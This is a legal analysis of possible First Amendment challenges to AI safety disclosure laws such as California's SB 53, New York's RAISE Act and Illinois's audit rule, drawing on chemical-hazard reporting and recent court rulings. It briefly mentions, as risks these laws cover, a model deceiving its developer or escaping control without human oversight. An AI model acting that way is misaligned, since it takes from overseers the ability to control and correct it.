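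The two laws have different enforcers, though. Private investors bring many securities suits, and Congress wrote the safe harbor to discourage weak ones. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. That role is closer to the SEC's, and the safe harbor does not limit SEC enforcement.

A safe harbor also would not settle the constitutional question. It could help a state show that its law does not unduly burden speech, since companies would risk less by being candid, but developers would still have to make the prediction. California's climate-risk reporting rule in *Sanchez* failed because of the judgments it required, and protection from lawsuits would not have changed them.

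### Worst-case chemical releases

The closest industrial counterpart to an AI risk report is the plan required by the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program. The program covers roughly 12,000 American sites, including refineries, fertilizer depots and water-treatment plants, that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each site must file a plan with the EPA and normally renew it every five years. The plan describes the site's accident history, prevention program and emergency arrangements, and includes a "worst-case release" analysis.

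The EPA prescribes most of the calculation. Suppose a water-treatment plant keeps several one-ton cylinders of chlorine, each containing 2,000 pounds. Its engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They take the largest amount that one vessel or pipe can hold. Here that is 2,000 pounds, even if the plant stores ten cylinders.
2. They assume that a toxic gas escapes completely in ten minutes, so the chlorine leaves at 200 pounds a minute.
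3. They assume a light wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, which keep the gas concentrated as it drifts.
4. They may count passive safeguards, such as an enclosing wall, that would survive the accident. They may not count safeguards that need power or a person to operate them.
5. They calculate how far the gas would travel before its concentration fell to a level that the EPA has set for each substance. For chlorine, that is about three parts per million.
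6. They draw a circle with that radius around the plant and estimate how many people live inside it.

The final number is usually much larger than the number of people a real accident would hurt, because the wind would carry the gas in one direction and workers would try to stop the leak. The plant reports what would happen under assumptions the government has chosen, and another engineer with the same inputs could check the answer. The plant does not have to say that the accident is likely or that it considers the site dangerous.

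Sites still use some judgment. A site may use the EPA's own tables or another recognized model, and different models can give different distances. It must also describe at least one "alternative" release that is more likely than the worst case, and its managers choose the scenario, such as a split hose or an overfilled tank. That choice is closer to an AI developer's decision about which attacks to test.

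### Why Congress limited access in 1999

The EPA originally meant to put the plans on the internet. Security officials and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search a national database for the sites where an attack would endanger the most people. In August 1999, weeks after the first plans were due, Congress exempted information about worst-case and alternative releases from public-records requests for at least a year and told the government to write rules for access to it.

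Under the rules issued in 2000, the public can read paper copies of the analyses in federal reading rooms after showing identification. Visitors may take notes but not photocopies. They may see the analyses for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, as well as those for sites near where they live or work. Officials who willfully release the restricted information can face criminal fines. Companies remained free to publish their own analyses, and Congress required them to hold public meetings to explain their plans.

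The 1999 law offers AI regulators one way to handle reports that could help an attacker, for instance by showing which safeguard failed in testing. SB 53 lets developers redact such details, while the 1999 law left the government in control of the sensitive part of reports. A state could follow the 1999 law by collecting full AI test results and showing them only to vetted readers. The public would then learn less, which would weaken the state's argument that the reports inform citizens.

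No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the worst-case analysis. Companies have fought chemical-safety rules on other grounds, such as cost, trade secrets and the limits of the agency's authority.

### Safety data sheets and toxic-release reports

Two older disclosure programs require different mixtures of fact and judgment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires chemical manufacturers and importers to classify the hazards of their products and write a safety data sheet for each hazardous one. The sheet has 16 standard sections, including fire-fighting measures, handling and toxicity. It goes to the businesses that buy the chemical, and employers must keep it where workers can read it.

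The manufacturer decides how to classify a chemical under OSHA's criteria, sometimes by weighing conflicting studies, and OSHA prescribes the warning for each category. The manufacturer must also state on the safety data sheet whether IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, has found the chemical potentially carcinogenic. A glyphosate manufacturer therefore has to report the same IARC finding that the Ninth Circuit would not let California require in a consumer warning. Context may explain the difference, since the sheet is a technical document that lists the finding among other toxicity data, but no appeals court appears to have tested that explanation.

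Safety data sheets are the easiest hazard disclosure to defend as commercial speech because they accompany a sale. AI developers' model cards are similar when they describe to a business customer what a model can do and how to use it safely.

Toxic-release reports are for the public. Congress required them in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above certain size and quantity thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures in a searchable database. Factories can use existing monitoring data or, if they have none, reasonable estimates. The law does not require them to install new instruments or to report whether the releases harmed anyone.

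Courts also seem not to have ruled on whether toxic-release reports violate the First Amendment, though the Second Circuit named them in its mercury decision as a program it did not want to endanger. These reports are easier to defend than California's cancer warnings because they give a quantity and let readers judge the danger.

### Prescribed methods and chosen methods

AI reports share some features with each of these programs, but the developer has far more control over the method.

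| Disclosure | Content | Who sets the method | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors in annual reports | Threats to the business | Managers, under a general standard | Investors |
| Worst-case release analysis | Distance and population at risk | EPA, with a choice of models | Officials, emergency planners and neighbors |
| Safety data sheet | Hazards, handling and toxicity | OSHA criteria, with the maker's judgment | Business customers and workers |
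| Toxic-release report | Quantities released in a year | Maker measures or estimates under EPA rules | Neighbors and the general public |
| AI framework and risk summaries | Thresholds, safeguards and assessments of danger | Each developer | General public, with some filings for officials only |

The hazard programs best support AI rules that require developers to report quantities and events. A developer that reports how many weapons questions its model answered correctly is in much the same position as a factory that reports its chemical releases. The chemical programs also show that a disclosure based on an estimate can still be factual if others can check how the company made the estimate.

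A state could also follow the approach of the worst-case rule and ask about a possible catastrophe without asking for an opinion on its likelihood. It could require developers to test a model with its safeguards switched off, using specified tools and a fixed number of attempts, and to report the result. A company that thought the scenario absurd could say so, as a chemical plant can explain that its worst case is very unlikely. The current AI laws leave these choices to each developer, so two careful companies could test the same model and publish different conclusions.

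The comparison is weakest in estimating harm from test results. Engineers can calculate how a gas disperses, and toxicologists have estimated what concentration injures people, but there is no accepted formula for converting an AI model's test score into expected casualties. A legislature that required this calculation would have to choose a formula that many experts would reject, and developers could then argue that the state had made them publish its theory of the danger.

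Letting developers choose the method avoids that complaint, but the reports then contain more of the company's own judgment, which is hard to defend in the Ninth Circuit after *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. The requirement to disclose risk factors in annual reports has survived even though they contain just as much judgment, but the special status of securities markets makes it a weaker precedent for SB 53.

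These disclosures also serve different audiences. A risk factor helps someone decide whether to buy a share, which links it to a transaction. The worst-case analysis and the toxic-release reports serve people who live near a site and may never buy anything from its owner. The AI laws have an even wider audience, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm anyone, wherever they live.

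A state could argue that if a report is noncommercial whenever its readers are potential victims rather than customers, the toxic-release program would seem to face strict scrutiny too. Few judges would welcome that result, and a court could avoid it by pointing to investors who use the data, as the *Sanchez* majority did for emissions. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the toxic-release database lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the EPA first published the figures. Investors in AI companies might react the same way to a bad safety report, but a state would need evidence that they do. The investor argument would also be harder to make for SB 53, which was written to protect the public from physical harm.

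## Can a court strike down a transparency law before it has been applied?

Companies rarely wait for a penalty before challenging a disclosure law. X, NetChoice and the climate plaintiffs all asked a court to stop the state from enforcing whole provisions, mostly through facial challenges. Since 2024, a company bringing a facial challenge has had to show how the law applies to everyone it covers. That is difficult when a law reaches thousands of websites, but it may be easier for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which impose their main duties on perhaps a dozen companies.

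### What Moody requires

The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which set aside lower-court rulings on the Florida and Texas social media laws. Outside free-speech cases, a party seeking to strike down a law in its entirety (a facial challenge) usually has to show that the law has no valid application, or at least no "plainly legitimate sweep". The Court applies a lower bar in First Amendment cases because an overbroad law can deter people from speaking. In those cases, a court can strike down a law that has many valid applications, but only if the invalid ones substantially outweigh them.

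Justice Elena Kagan's opinion sets out the work that a court must do:

1. Determine what the law covers, including which companies and which of their services.
2. Decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment.
3. Weigh the invalid applications against the valid ones.

The lower courts had skipped most of this analysis. Both sides had argued as if the laws governed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. At oral argument, the justices asked whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo and rides on Uber, and nobody had clear answers. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts.

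The same count applies to the requirement in both states that platforms explain why they removed a post, because the burden could easily vary from one service to another. A platform that removes millions of posts a day might moderate less if it had to justify each removal, while a craft marketplace that deletes a few abusive reviews could write the explanations in an afternoon.

*Moody* puts most of the burden on the challenger, who must produce evidence about companies that are not in the case and may not want to help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurrence that the task might be impossible for laws covering so many kinds of platforms. The Court justified this burden by saying that facial claims often rest on speculation and can stop officials from applying a law in constitutional ways.

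### Why the reporting duties still fell

The same three Ninth Circuit judges heard *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* on a single day, sixteen days after *Moody*. The parties had written their briefs under the older approach. The panel remarked in both opinions that nobody had paid much attention to the requirements for a facial challenge, but it still blocked the main reporting duties.

In *NetChoice*, Judge Smith reasoned that the duty to assess risks to children raised the same First Amendment issue for every covered business. Even a business that concluded its service exposed children to no harmful content, and so left the subject out of its report, would first have to ask what content was harmful. The court therefore did not need to consider how the duty would apply to hypothetical companies.

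Most of the provisions that the panel sent back to Judge Freeman raised no such common issue on their face. In analyzing the ban on dark patterns, for example, she did not address whether features such as endless scrolling or automatic video play are speech.

A less noticed part of the opinion is more useful to states. One provision required businesses to give privacy information and terms of service in language that children could understand. The panel agreed that this provision compelled speech in every application, but it refused to uphold the facial challenge because most of that speech was probably factual and uncontroversial. A developer bringing a facial challenge to SB 53 must therefore show that the compulsion is unconstitutional in a substantial share of cases, not just that the law makes every covered company publish something.

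In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit allowed the facial challenge on the same ground. X cited statements by California officials to show that the state wanted to pressure platforms into changing their policies. The panel considered the pressure but held that the officials' motives played no role in the facial challenge. If an AI developer quoted a legislator's hostile remarks about AI companies, a court would probably respond the same way.

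This approach is practical, but it omits part of the analysis *Moody* requires. Two companies that face the same question can have different claims. The categories in AB 587 included the distribution of controlled substances, and a platform that defines drug dealing reveals much less about its politics than one that defines misinformation. The panel did not weigh the categories separately. It may have thought the drug category was too small to change the balance, but it did not say so.

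### Facial claims that failed

Later panels have been stricter about laws whose effects vary. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's SB 976, which restricts personalized feeds for minors. The court accepted that some feed algorithms may express a platform's views, but said this depends on the facts of each one. It found that NetChoice had not shown that the law's invalid applications substantially outweighed its valid ones. NetChoice's facial claim succeeded only against a rule about showing minors how many likes a post has. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2026) calls the reasoning inconsistent, because the court faulted NetChoice for offering too little evidence on one part of the law while blocking another.

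In the March 2026 decision on the children's code, Judge Smith likewise rejected NetChoice's challenge to the coverage definition, which has six indicators. The AI laws define covered developers by computing power and revenue, so it is even harder to argue that their coverage depends on content.

In the 2026 climate ruling, the majority upheld or blocked each type of report for every covered company, without separating power producers from software firms. According to Mondaq, the trial judge had decided before the appeal to wait until after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, to rule on the business groups' request for final judgment on the speech claim. The state therefore still has a chance to show how its reporting rules affect different companies.

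In xAI's case, the court has not finished the first step of the *Moody* analysis, identifying the law's applications, because it has not settled what AB 2013 requires. xAI pointed out that the law refers in some places to data used to train a model and in others to data used to develop it. In the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal wrote that settling the law's meaning would require more evidence, including how the industry uses those terms. The law also applies to products as different as Grok and a small company's medical chatbot, and a summary that exposes one developer's editorial choices may be an innocuous list for another.

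### A short list of companies

The AI safety laws make the first step of *Moody* much easier. A judge could name nearly every large developer covered by SB 53, and the list would not include unexpected companies such as Etsy or Venmo. The framework duty also covers the same ten topics for each company. A challenger can fairly argue, as in *NetChoice*, that every application raises the same issue.

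The result may depend on what counts as an application. Suppose twelve developers each address ten topics, and a court decides that three of the topics compel protected opinions. If each answer is an application, 36 of the 120 are invalid. A facial challenge to the entire framework duty would then probably fail, though a challenge to the three topics alone could succeed. If each document is an application, all twelve contain invalid demands. *Moody* does not require courts to count applications mechanically, but the example shows why a state will want the court to assess the law topic by topic and a challenger will want it to consider each document as a whole.

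Ninth Circuit decisions support both sides. The *NetChoice* panel blocked the entire assessment even though it left open whether two of the eight questions could stand alone. The *Sanchez* majority considered the types of emissions report separately but treated Scope 3 as a single category.

Developers have had to post frameworks in California since January 2026, so a judge can read what the law has produced, which is evidence the *NetChoice* judges lacked. If most of the text describes test methods and security procedures, the state can argue that the law's valid applications predominate. The challenger has evidence against that argument if every report contains a forecast of catastrophe that the company would rather not publish.

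The same record suits an as-applied challenge. A developer could identify the sentences it objects to and ask the court to excuse it from writing them, without proving anything about its competitors. The claim would be weak for a company that had voluntarily published similar material before 2026, because the state could ask what the law had added. In New York and Illinois, where the framework duties had not taken effect by late 2026, a court would have to rely on the statutes and on reports written for California.

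### Who may sue before enforcement

A company can challenge a law without breaking it first. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement. A large developer that wants to leave catastrophic risk out of its published framework should meet that test, since it risks a civil penalty.

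Smaller frontier developers have a harder case because the main penalty clause does not cover them. A smaller developer that objects to the basic report would have to show another realistic threat, such as a suit under California's Unfair Competition Law. A company that says it would publish the same report anyway would also struggle to show an injury.

A trade association can sue for its members if they could sue on their own, the issue is relevant to its purpose, and the case does not require individual members to participate. The last condition often defeats as-applied claims. In the SB 976 case, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not bring its as-applied claim against the feed restrictions because the answer would depend on each member's algorithm. An association that challenges the framework duty on its face avoids this problem, but if it objects to what particular reports reveal,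 the developers will probably have to appear.

A suit can also come too early. The SB 976 panel found the challenge to the law's age-verification rules unripe, meaning the dispute was not yet definite enough to decide. A developer would probably have to wait for a specific rule before challenging the New York office's power to demand more disclosure. A challenge to Illinois's audit duty is closer to ripe because the duty's main terms are already in the statute, although it does not begin until 2028.

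A challenger that shows it will probably win on the speech claim rarely fails the rest of the test for a preliminary injunction. The *X Corp.* panel treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm, and held that protecting constitutional rights is always in the public interest.

### Why an injunction protects only the plaintiffs

Before 2025, a federal judge who found a law invalid on its face would often block it for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute about the president's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not extend it to everyone else. The case concerned a federal policy, but the ruling also limits injunctions against state laws because its reasoning is about the powers of federal courts.

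A successful facial challenge therefore protects fewer companies than it once did. If xAI alone obtained an injunction against SB 53, OpenAI and Google would still have to comply with the law. If a trade association won, the injunction would protect its members. Other developers could cite the ruling, and a published Ninth Circuit opinion would bind federal trial judges in California. But it would not bind California's state courts, where the Attorney General could still seek penalties from a company that had not sued.

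*CASA* left open the possibility of class actions, in which one plaintiff represents everyone in the same position. Class actions will probably not help large AI developers, because a class must have too many members for each to join the suit individually, and a dozen wealthy companies can each join.

In the climate litigation, the scope of the injunction was unclear. The Ninth Circuit's two-sentence order of November 2025 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), an earlier stage of *Sanchez*, grants the motion for an injunction pending appeal "as to the enforcement of Senate Bill 261" and does not specify whom it protects. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* reads the order as protecting the members of the business groups that sued. The order's scope did not matter in practice, because the Air Resources Board then announced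 that it would not enforce the January 2026 deadline against any company. California's Attorney General could make the same choice about SB 53, but under *CASA* a federal court could not force him to.

### What survives when one duty falls

Severability, or whether the rest of a law survives when a court strikes down part of it, is a question of state law, even in federal court. For SB 253, California's three tests are whether the remaining text still makes sense (grammatical), whether it can work alone (functional), and whether the legislature would have passed it without the invalid part (volitional).

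SB 53 has a severability clause, which covers both its provisions and their applications. The children's code had no such clause, but the 2024 panel still preserved parts of it. It blocked provisions that referred to the assessments but found that an advisory working group could continue without them. The panel thought it was a close question whether the legislature would have wanted the Attorney General to enforce the other duties without the 90-day grace period, which depended on the assessments.

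The grammatical test would cause the most trouble for SB 53 if a court struck down the whole framework duty. The duty to follow the framework and the ban on misleading statements about compliance with it would then have nothing to refer to. Some of the risk summaries in the transparency reports also depend on the framework. The requirements to report incidents and disclose basic facts about each model, the general ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, and the whistleblower protections could all operate without it.

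If a court struck down only certain topics in the framework, the rest would be easier to save, because the statute lists the topics separately. To pass SB 53, the legislature accepted confidential summaries in place of public ones and a much lower maximum penalty. This suggests that it preferred a weaker law to none, which helps satisfy the volitional test. The severability clause's reference to applications might also let a court excuse one developer from one statement and leave the duty in force for other developers.

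New York courts similarly ask whether the legislature, had it foreseen that part of a statute would be invalid, would have wanted to keep the rest or discard it all, a test Judge Benjamin Cardozo framed in 1920. They treat a severability clause as evidence of what the legislature wanted, but not as decisive. The RAISE Act's ownership statements and 72-hour incident reports do not depend on the framework, so they would probably survive if a court struck the framework requirement. New York could also argue that its legislature wanted rules in line with California's, because the rewritten act closely resembles SB 53, but that argument would weaken if a court had already struck the same duty from California's law.

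## Which duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are most likely to fall?

Each duty needs its own assessment because a court could strike one and keep the rest. No court has ruled on any of them. The estimates here are based on the Ninth Circuit's decisions up to November 2026, which govern a federal challenge in California. New York's precedents are more favorable to disclosure laws, so the same duty would usually be safer there.

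### Basic facts about a model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a model's release date, the "languages supported", its types of output, its "intended uses" and any "generally applicable restrictions" on use. A challenger could object only to "intended uses", because it concerns purpose, much as xAI objects to two topics in AB 2013. But a developer that says its model is for writing software is describing a product, and restrictions on use are terms of a deal. The closest precedent is *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld mandatory reports about drugs "available for purchase on the market".

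The hardest case for the state would be a nonprofit laboratory that trained a very large model and gave it away. The laboratory would sell nothing, would collect no data from people who ran the model on their own computers, and could argue that its release notes are scientific publishing. But it would probably earn too little for the main penalty clause to apply, and its claim would not help a company that sells its models. The risk to this duty is very low.

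### Publishing a framework that already exists

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. For a company that already has a framework, the only new burden is publishing it.

Such a company could cite the footnote in *X Corp.* that gave little weight to the fact that platforms had to report only positions they already held. California can reply that the same panel accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, and objected to compelled opinions about them. Business customers also have reasons to read a framework. For example, a hospital that sends patient records to a model would want to know how the developer secures its systems and responds to incidents.

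A duty only to publish a framework is at low risk of being struck down. Leading developers published frameworks before 2026, which helps the state by suggesting that the documents have commercial value and that the burden is small. It also helps challengers, because the *Sanchez* majority treated voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to California's climate reports, and a developer could argue that voluntary disclosure of AI risk is already working. The state can answer that a company can stop at any time and is most likely to stop when it has bad news.

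### Writing a framework on the state's topics

A developer with no framework has a better claim. It would have to publish one that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If it never hires outside evaluators, it would have to admit that publicly and invite criticism, like the platforms with no misinformation policy in *X Corp.*

Most of the topics are much less political than AB 587's, however. Six of the ten concern operations: the technical standards a company follows, its outside evaluators, when it updates the framework, how it secures unreleased weights, how it responds to incidents, and how it makes sure its staff carry out the framework. A company can answer these with facts about its own procedures, so a court that assessed the law topic by topic would have little reason to strike them down. The other four require judgments about danger: the thresholds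 for catastrophic risk, the safeguards that go with them, the adequacy of those safeguards before release, and the risk from internal use.

SB 53's wording also helps California, because a company can describe how it "approaches" a topic in a few sentences. The *Stolfi* majority upheld Oregon's requirement to give reasons partly because a short list would satisfy it. The RAISE Act requires each description to be "in detail", which makes a short answer risky. A developer suing over that law could argue that the state is forcing it to explain its thinking, but it would have to do so in a district where Judge Cronan has already upheld New York's content-moderation law.

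### Defining the thresholds

The most vulnerable part of the framework is the requirement that a developer describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists openness about these thresholds as one of SB 53's three main requirements, so losing it would matter.

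The requirement to describe risk thresholds resembles AB 587's requirement that platforms say whether they defined hate speech, because it makes developers say how they define danger. An executive who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy must still classify the company's models using the state's concept of catastrophe or disclose that the company has no threshold.

California can reply that a threshold is an operating rule. Suppose a developer decides to delay any model that helps biology students complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as students who have only a search engine. People may dispute the number, but the rule still describes what the company will do. Judge Cronan's theory that a definition is a term of the contract with users fits thresholds less well, because developers do not normally promise customers that they will hold a model back.

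Much depends on whether a court sees AI catastrophe as a political subject, like climate policy, or a technical one. California has some good evidence that the subject crosses party lines. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal from a bipartisan pair of House members that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. But AI risk could become a partisan issue before any court rules, and the same sentence in a framework would then look more like a political statement. The chance that this duty falls is substantial but somewhat below even.

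### Is a risk summary closer to emissions data or to a climate-risk report?

With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks", their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps the developer took under its framework. These summaries partly resemble both the Scope 1 emissions disclosures that survived in *Sanchez* and the SB 261 reports that did not.

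Like Scope 1 data, disclosures of completed safety work describe what the company itself has done. They also accompany a product. The majority had to compare emissions figures to product warnings in capital markets, whereas a statement that a model can find flaws in banking software describes a hazard of a product that customers can buy.

Like an SB 261 report, a summary may contain a forecast on a subject the state chose, because the statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk. But the majority objected more specifically that SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question", as WilmerHale quotes it. Whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is speculative and contested, but it is not a policy question, because a developer can answer it without saying what the government should do or how the threat should change its business.

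The amount of opinion in a summary also depends on the developer. If a company's framework requires extra safeguards above a score of 60 on a weapons test, its summary can just report a score of 40. If the framework relies on a committee's overall impression, the summary has to convey that impression. A company that chose the second method has a weaker objection to describing the outcome, and the variation among companies makes a facial challenge harder. The challenger would answer that even the first company had to decide that 60 was the right number.

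The test results, the role of evaluators and the steps taken seem to belong with Scope 1 data. An overall judgment of danger seems closer to SB 261, though not quite as political. The act lists these items separately, so a court could protect a developer from having to state the judgment and keep the rest. It might not, since the *Sanchez* majority did not divide up SB 261 this way. The overall judgments have about an even chance of being struck down, and the risk to the rest is low unless a court treats the summary as a single duty.

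### Does misuse by customers resemble Scope 3?

A developer could also compare the summaries to the Scope 3 emissions disclosure requirement, which failed because those emissions came from other people's conduct. If a stranger uses a model to build a weapon, the stranger causes the harm, and the developer cannot know how many such people exist or how skilled they are.

The comparison with Scope 3 emissions works for only part of the report. A company needs its suppliers' data to calculate those emissions accurately, but a developer can test its own model. Two of the three kinds of event in the statutory definition involve a model acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control, so they don't require a malicious customer. And manufacturers have long warned about what customers might do with a product, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. The comparison becomes a problem for the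 state only if a report must estimate how likely people are to attempt an attack. A developer can avoid most of that estimating by assuming a user who wants to do harm and reporting what the model can do.

### Does it matter that the laws are not about lawful speech?

California's best argument for distinguishing *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* is that SB 53 concerns mass casualties and property damage, not lawful speech. That argument doesn't distinguish *Sanchez*, because SB 261, the law challenged in that case, didn't concern online posts either.

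It helps more at the next stage, when a court looks for less restrictive alternatives. The *NetChoice* panel could suggest content filters and parental education because the danger came from what children might see, but neither would stop a cyberattack.

A developer may reply that its safeguards consist largely of refusing to write certain things. According to Baker Botts, xAI's complaint against Colorado also claimed that the state's law burdened users' right to receive information. That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers choose their safeguards and excludes harm from information already available elsewhere. In Colorado, xAI said the state was trying to change Grok's answers.

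### Models that nobody outside the company uses

A framework must also explain how the developer manages risk from using its models internally. The *Stolfi* rationale does not fit this requirement, because there is no product on the market and no customer to inform.

*Sanchez* gives California another argument. The majority tied emissions data to a company's own operations and to investors' decisions, not to anything the company sold. Leading AI developers raise large sums from investors, who would lose money if a model escaped control and damaged other companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows how such losses could arise. The state would still need evidence that investors use this information, and the connection would be weak for a developer that finances itself. The risk of being struck down is about the same as for thresholds.

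### Giving reasons for a change

The duty to justify changes to a safety framework is probably the easiest to attack. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. *X Corp.* protects a company's reasons for its policies, and this clause explicitly requires a developer to give its reasons, which it cannot do by publishing a test score.

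If a company drops a safeguard because a rival has released a similar model without one, it must disclose that embarrassing reason. If it gives a more flattering explanation instead, it risks a penalty for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

California's best precedent is again *Stolfi*, which allowed Oregon to ask for the factors behind a price increase. California can add that the Fifth Circuit considered a company's reason for buying its own shares purely factual. Both comparisons have weaknesses. Oregon's law had drug makers explain the price of a product people were buying, and the state published the filing. A developer may change its safety framework without selling anything, and it has to post the explanation itself. "Justification" is also a more loaded word than "factors", because it suggests that the company must defend itself. A court could partly address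 these problems by reading the word to mean a brief explanation.

The clause has about an even chance of being struck down, but losing it would do the public little harm, since anyone could compare the old and new frameworks and ask the company about the difference. The greater danger to the state is the opinion a court might write. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend. California could remove the problem by requiring only a description of what changed.

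### Illinois' audits

Illinois can require a developer to hire an auditor and give the auditor access to its files, because those duties regulate conduct. The duty to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report is vulnerable, because the report may include a finding that the company has materially departed from its own framework. A developer would cite *Pacific Gas & Electric*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not require a utility to include a consumer group's messages in its billing envelopes.

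A challenger would also cite a 2006 Seventh Circuit ruling, which binds federal trial judges in Illinois. The court struck down a state law that required shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. It reasoned that deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion, unlike saying whether a product contains a particular chemical.

Illinois can answer that the developer picks the auditor, who measures the company against the company's own document. Listed companies already publish an outside auditor's opinion of their accounts, and larger ones must add an opinion of their internal controls. But AI auditors lack the detailed common standards that accountants work under, so TechNet's complaint about subjective audits has some constitutional force. The objection would be weaker if a recognized standards body published criteria before the audits start in 2028. The risk that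 courts strike down the audit requirement is moderate.

### Could these duties survive strict scrutiny?

If a court classifies any of these statements as noncommercial speech, it will ask whether the duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California should easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but narrow tailoring would be much harder to prove.

The *Sanchez* majority said that a state wanting lower emissions could regulate emissions. A developer could likewise argue that a state wanting safer models should require safeguards. California has a better reply here than it had on climate. Engineers know how to measure and cut carbon dioxide emissions, but nobody has agreed on which safeguards make a frontier model safe enough. A state that mandated safeguards now would be guessing, and officials would learn from the disclosures what to require.

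The challenger's other alternative comes from SB 53 itself, which lets developers send their internal-use summaries to the state in confidence. A developer could ask why it can't send its other risk summaries the same way. California would answer that the public has a stake in models it can already use, and that the *NetChoice* panel criticized confidential reports for leaving the public uninformed. Both points are fair, but the state would still be defending a speech mandate under a test that very few such mandates pass, and it would probably lose most of the duties that reach this stage.

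### The duties ranked

The table runs from the most exposed duty to the least, and includes the regulator filings, incident reports and false-statement ban.

| Rank | Duty | Closest precedent | Point most likely to decide it | Risk in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Justify changes to the framework | *X Corp.* on reasons for policies | Whether technical reasons get the same protection as political ones | About even |
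| 2 | Publish overall judgments of a new model's danger | SB 261 in *Sanchez* | Whether a technical forecast counts as ideological | About even |
| 3 | Describe thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, and internal-use risk | AB 587's definitions in *X Corp.* | Whether a threshold is a rule or an opinion | Substantial |
| 4 | Send internal-use summaries to officials | *NetChoice*; *Full Value* for the state | Whether a confidential filing gets milder review | Moderate |
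| 5 | Publish audit results (Illinois only) | *Pacific Gas & Electric* | Whether agreed audit standards exist | Moderate, in the Seventh Circuit |
| 6 | Report a model's deception as an incident | *NetChoice*; nuclear reporting rules for the state | Whether the company must call its own model more dangerous | Moderate |
| 7 | Avoid misleading statements outside commercial speech | *Alvarez* and *Madigan* | Whether carelessness is enough for a penalty | Moderate, mainly as applied |
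| 8 | Describe standards, security, governance and other operations | Existing policies in *X Corp.* | Whether the court takes the topics one by one | Low |
| 9 | Publish test results, evaluators' role and steps taken | Scope 1 and 2 in *Sanchez* | Whether these stand apart from the overall judgment | Low |
| 10 | File ownership statements (New York and Illinois) | *Full Value* | Whether disclosure deters investors | Low, in other circuits |
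| 11 | Report incidents that caused death or injury | Drug side-effect reports | Little in dispute except causation | Very low |
| 12 | Avoid misleading statements in commercial speech | *Central Hudson* | Whether the statement misleads | Very low |
| 13 | Publish basic model facts | *Stolfi* | Little in dispute | Very low |

These rankings assume a challenge by a large developer with a well-prepared case. They would change most if the Ninth Circuit in xAI's appeal or the Supreme Court in the Oregon drug case redefined commercial speech, because the outcomes for most of the higher-ranked duties depend on that definition.

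### Who might sue

No developer or trade group appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by late November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most obvious plaintiffs, backed the Illinois law, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. That support would make it awkward for either company to claim that the same duties violate its rights.

xAI is the likeliest plaintiff. It has sued California over training data and Colorado over bias, and its affiliate X challenged the content-moderation laws in California and New York. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who opposes xAI in the training-data case, told Transformer that the company arguably "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". Its Colorado complaint shows how it might proceed. It attacked the state's disclosure duties separately from the rules about Grok's answers, and added claims that the law was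 vague and regulated business outside the state. A claim of the last kind would be weak in California, where xAI has its headquarters, but more plausible against New York or Illinois.

A trade association could sue on its members' behalf, sparing them the publicity. On 29 October 2026, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a farmers' group, the Western Growers Association, to challenge a law protecting workers who skip employers' meetings on politics or religion. The group had sued before the law took effect. The court accepted that some members had held such meetings, would continue to without the law, and faced a credible threat of enforcement. It then applied strict scrutiny and kept the law blocked.

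NetChoice is the obvious candidate to bring a challenge, since its members include Google and Meta. It is still suing California over compelled speech. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports on NetChoice's October challenge to AB 56, which requires warnings on social media. To follow the farmers' example against SB 53, though, an association would need at least one large developer among its members that wants to leave something out of its reports. Fewer than about a dozen companies could claim that injury, and those that advertise their safety work would be reluctant to come forward.

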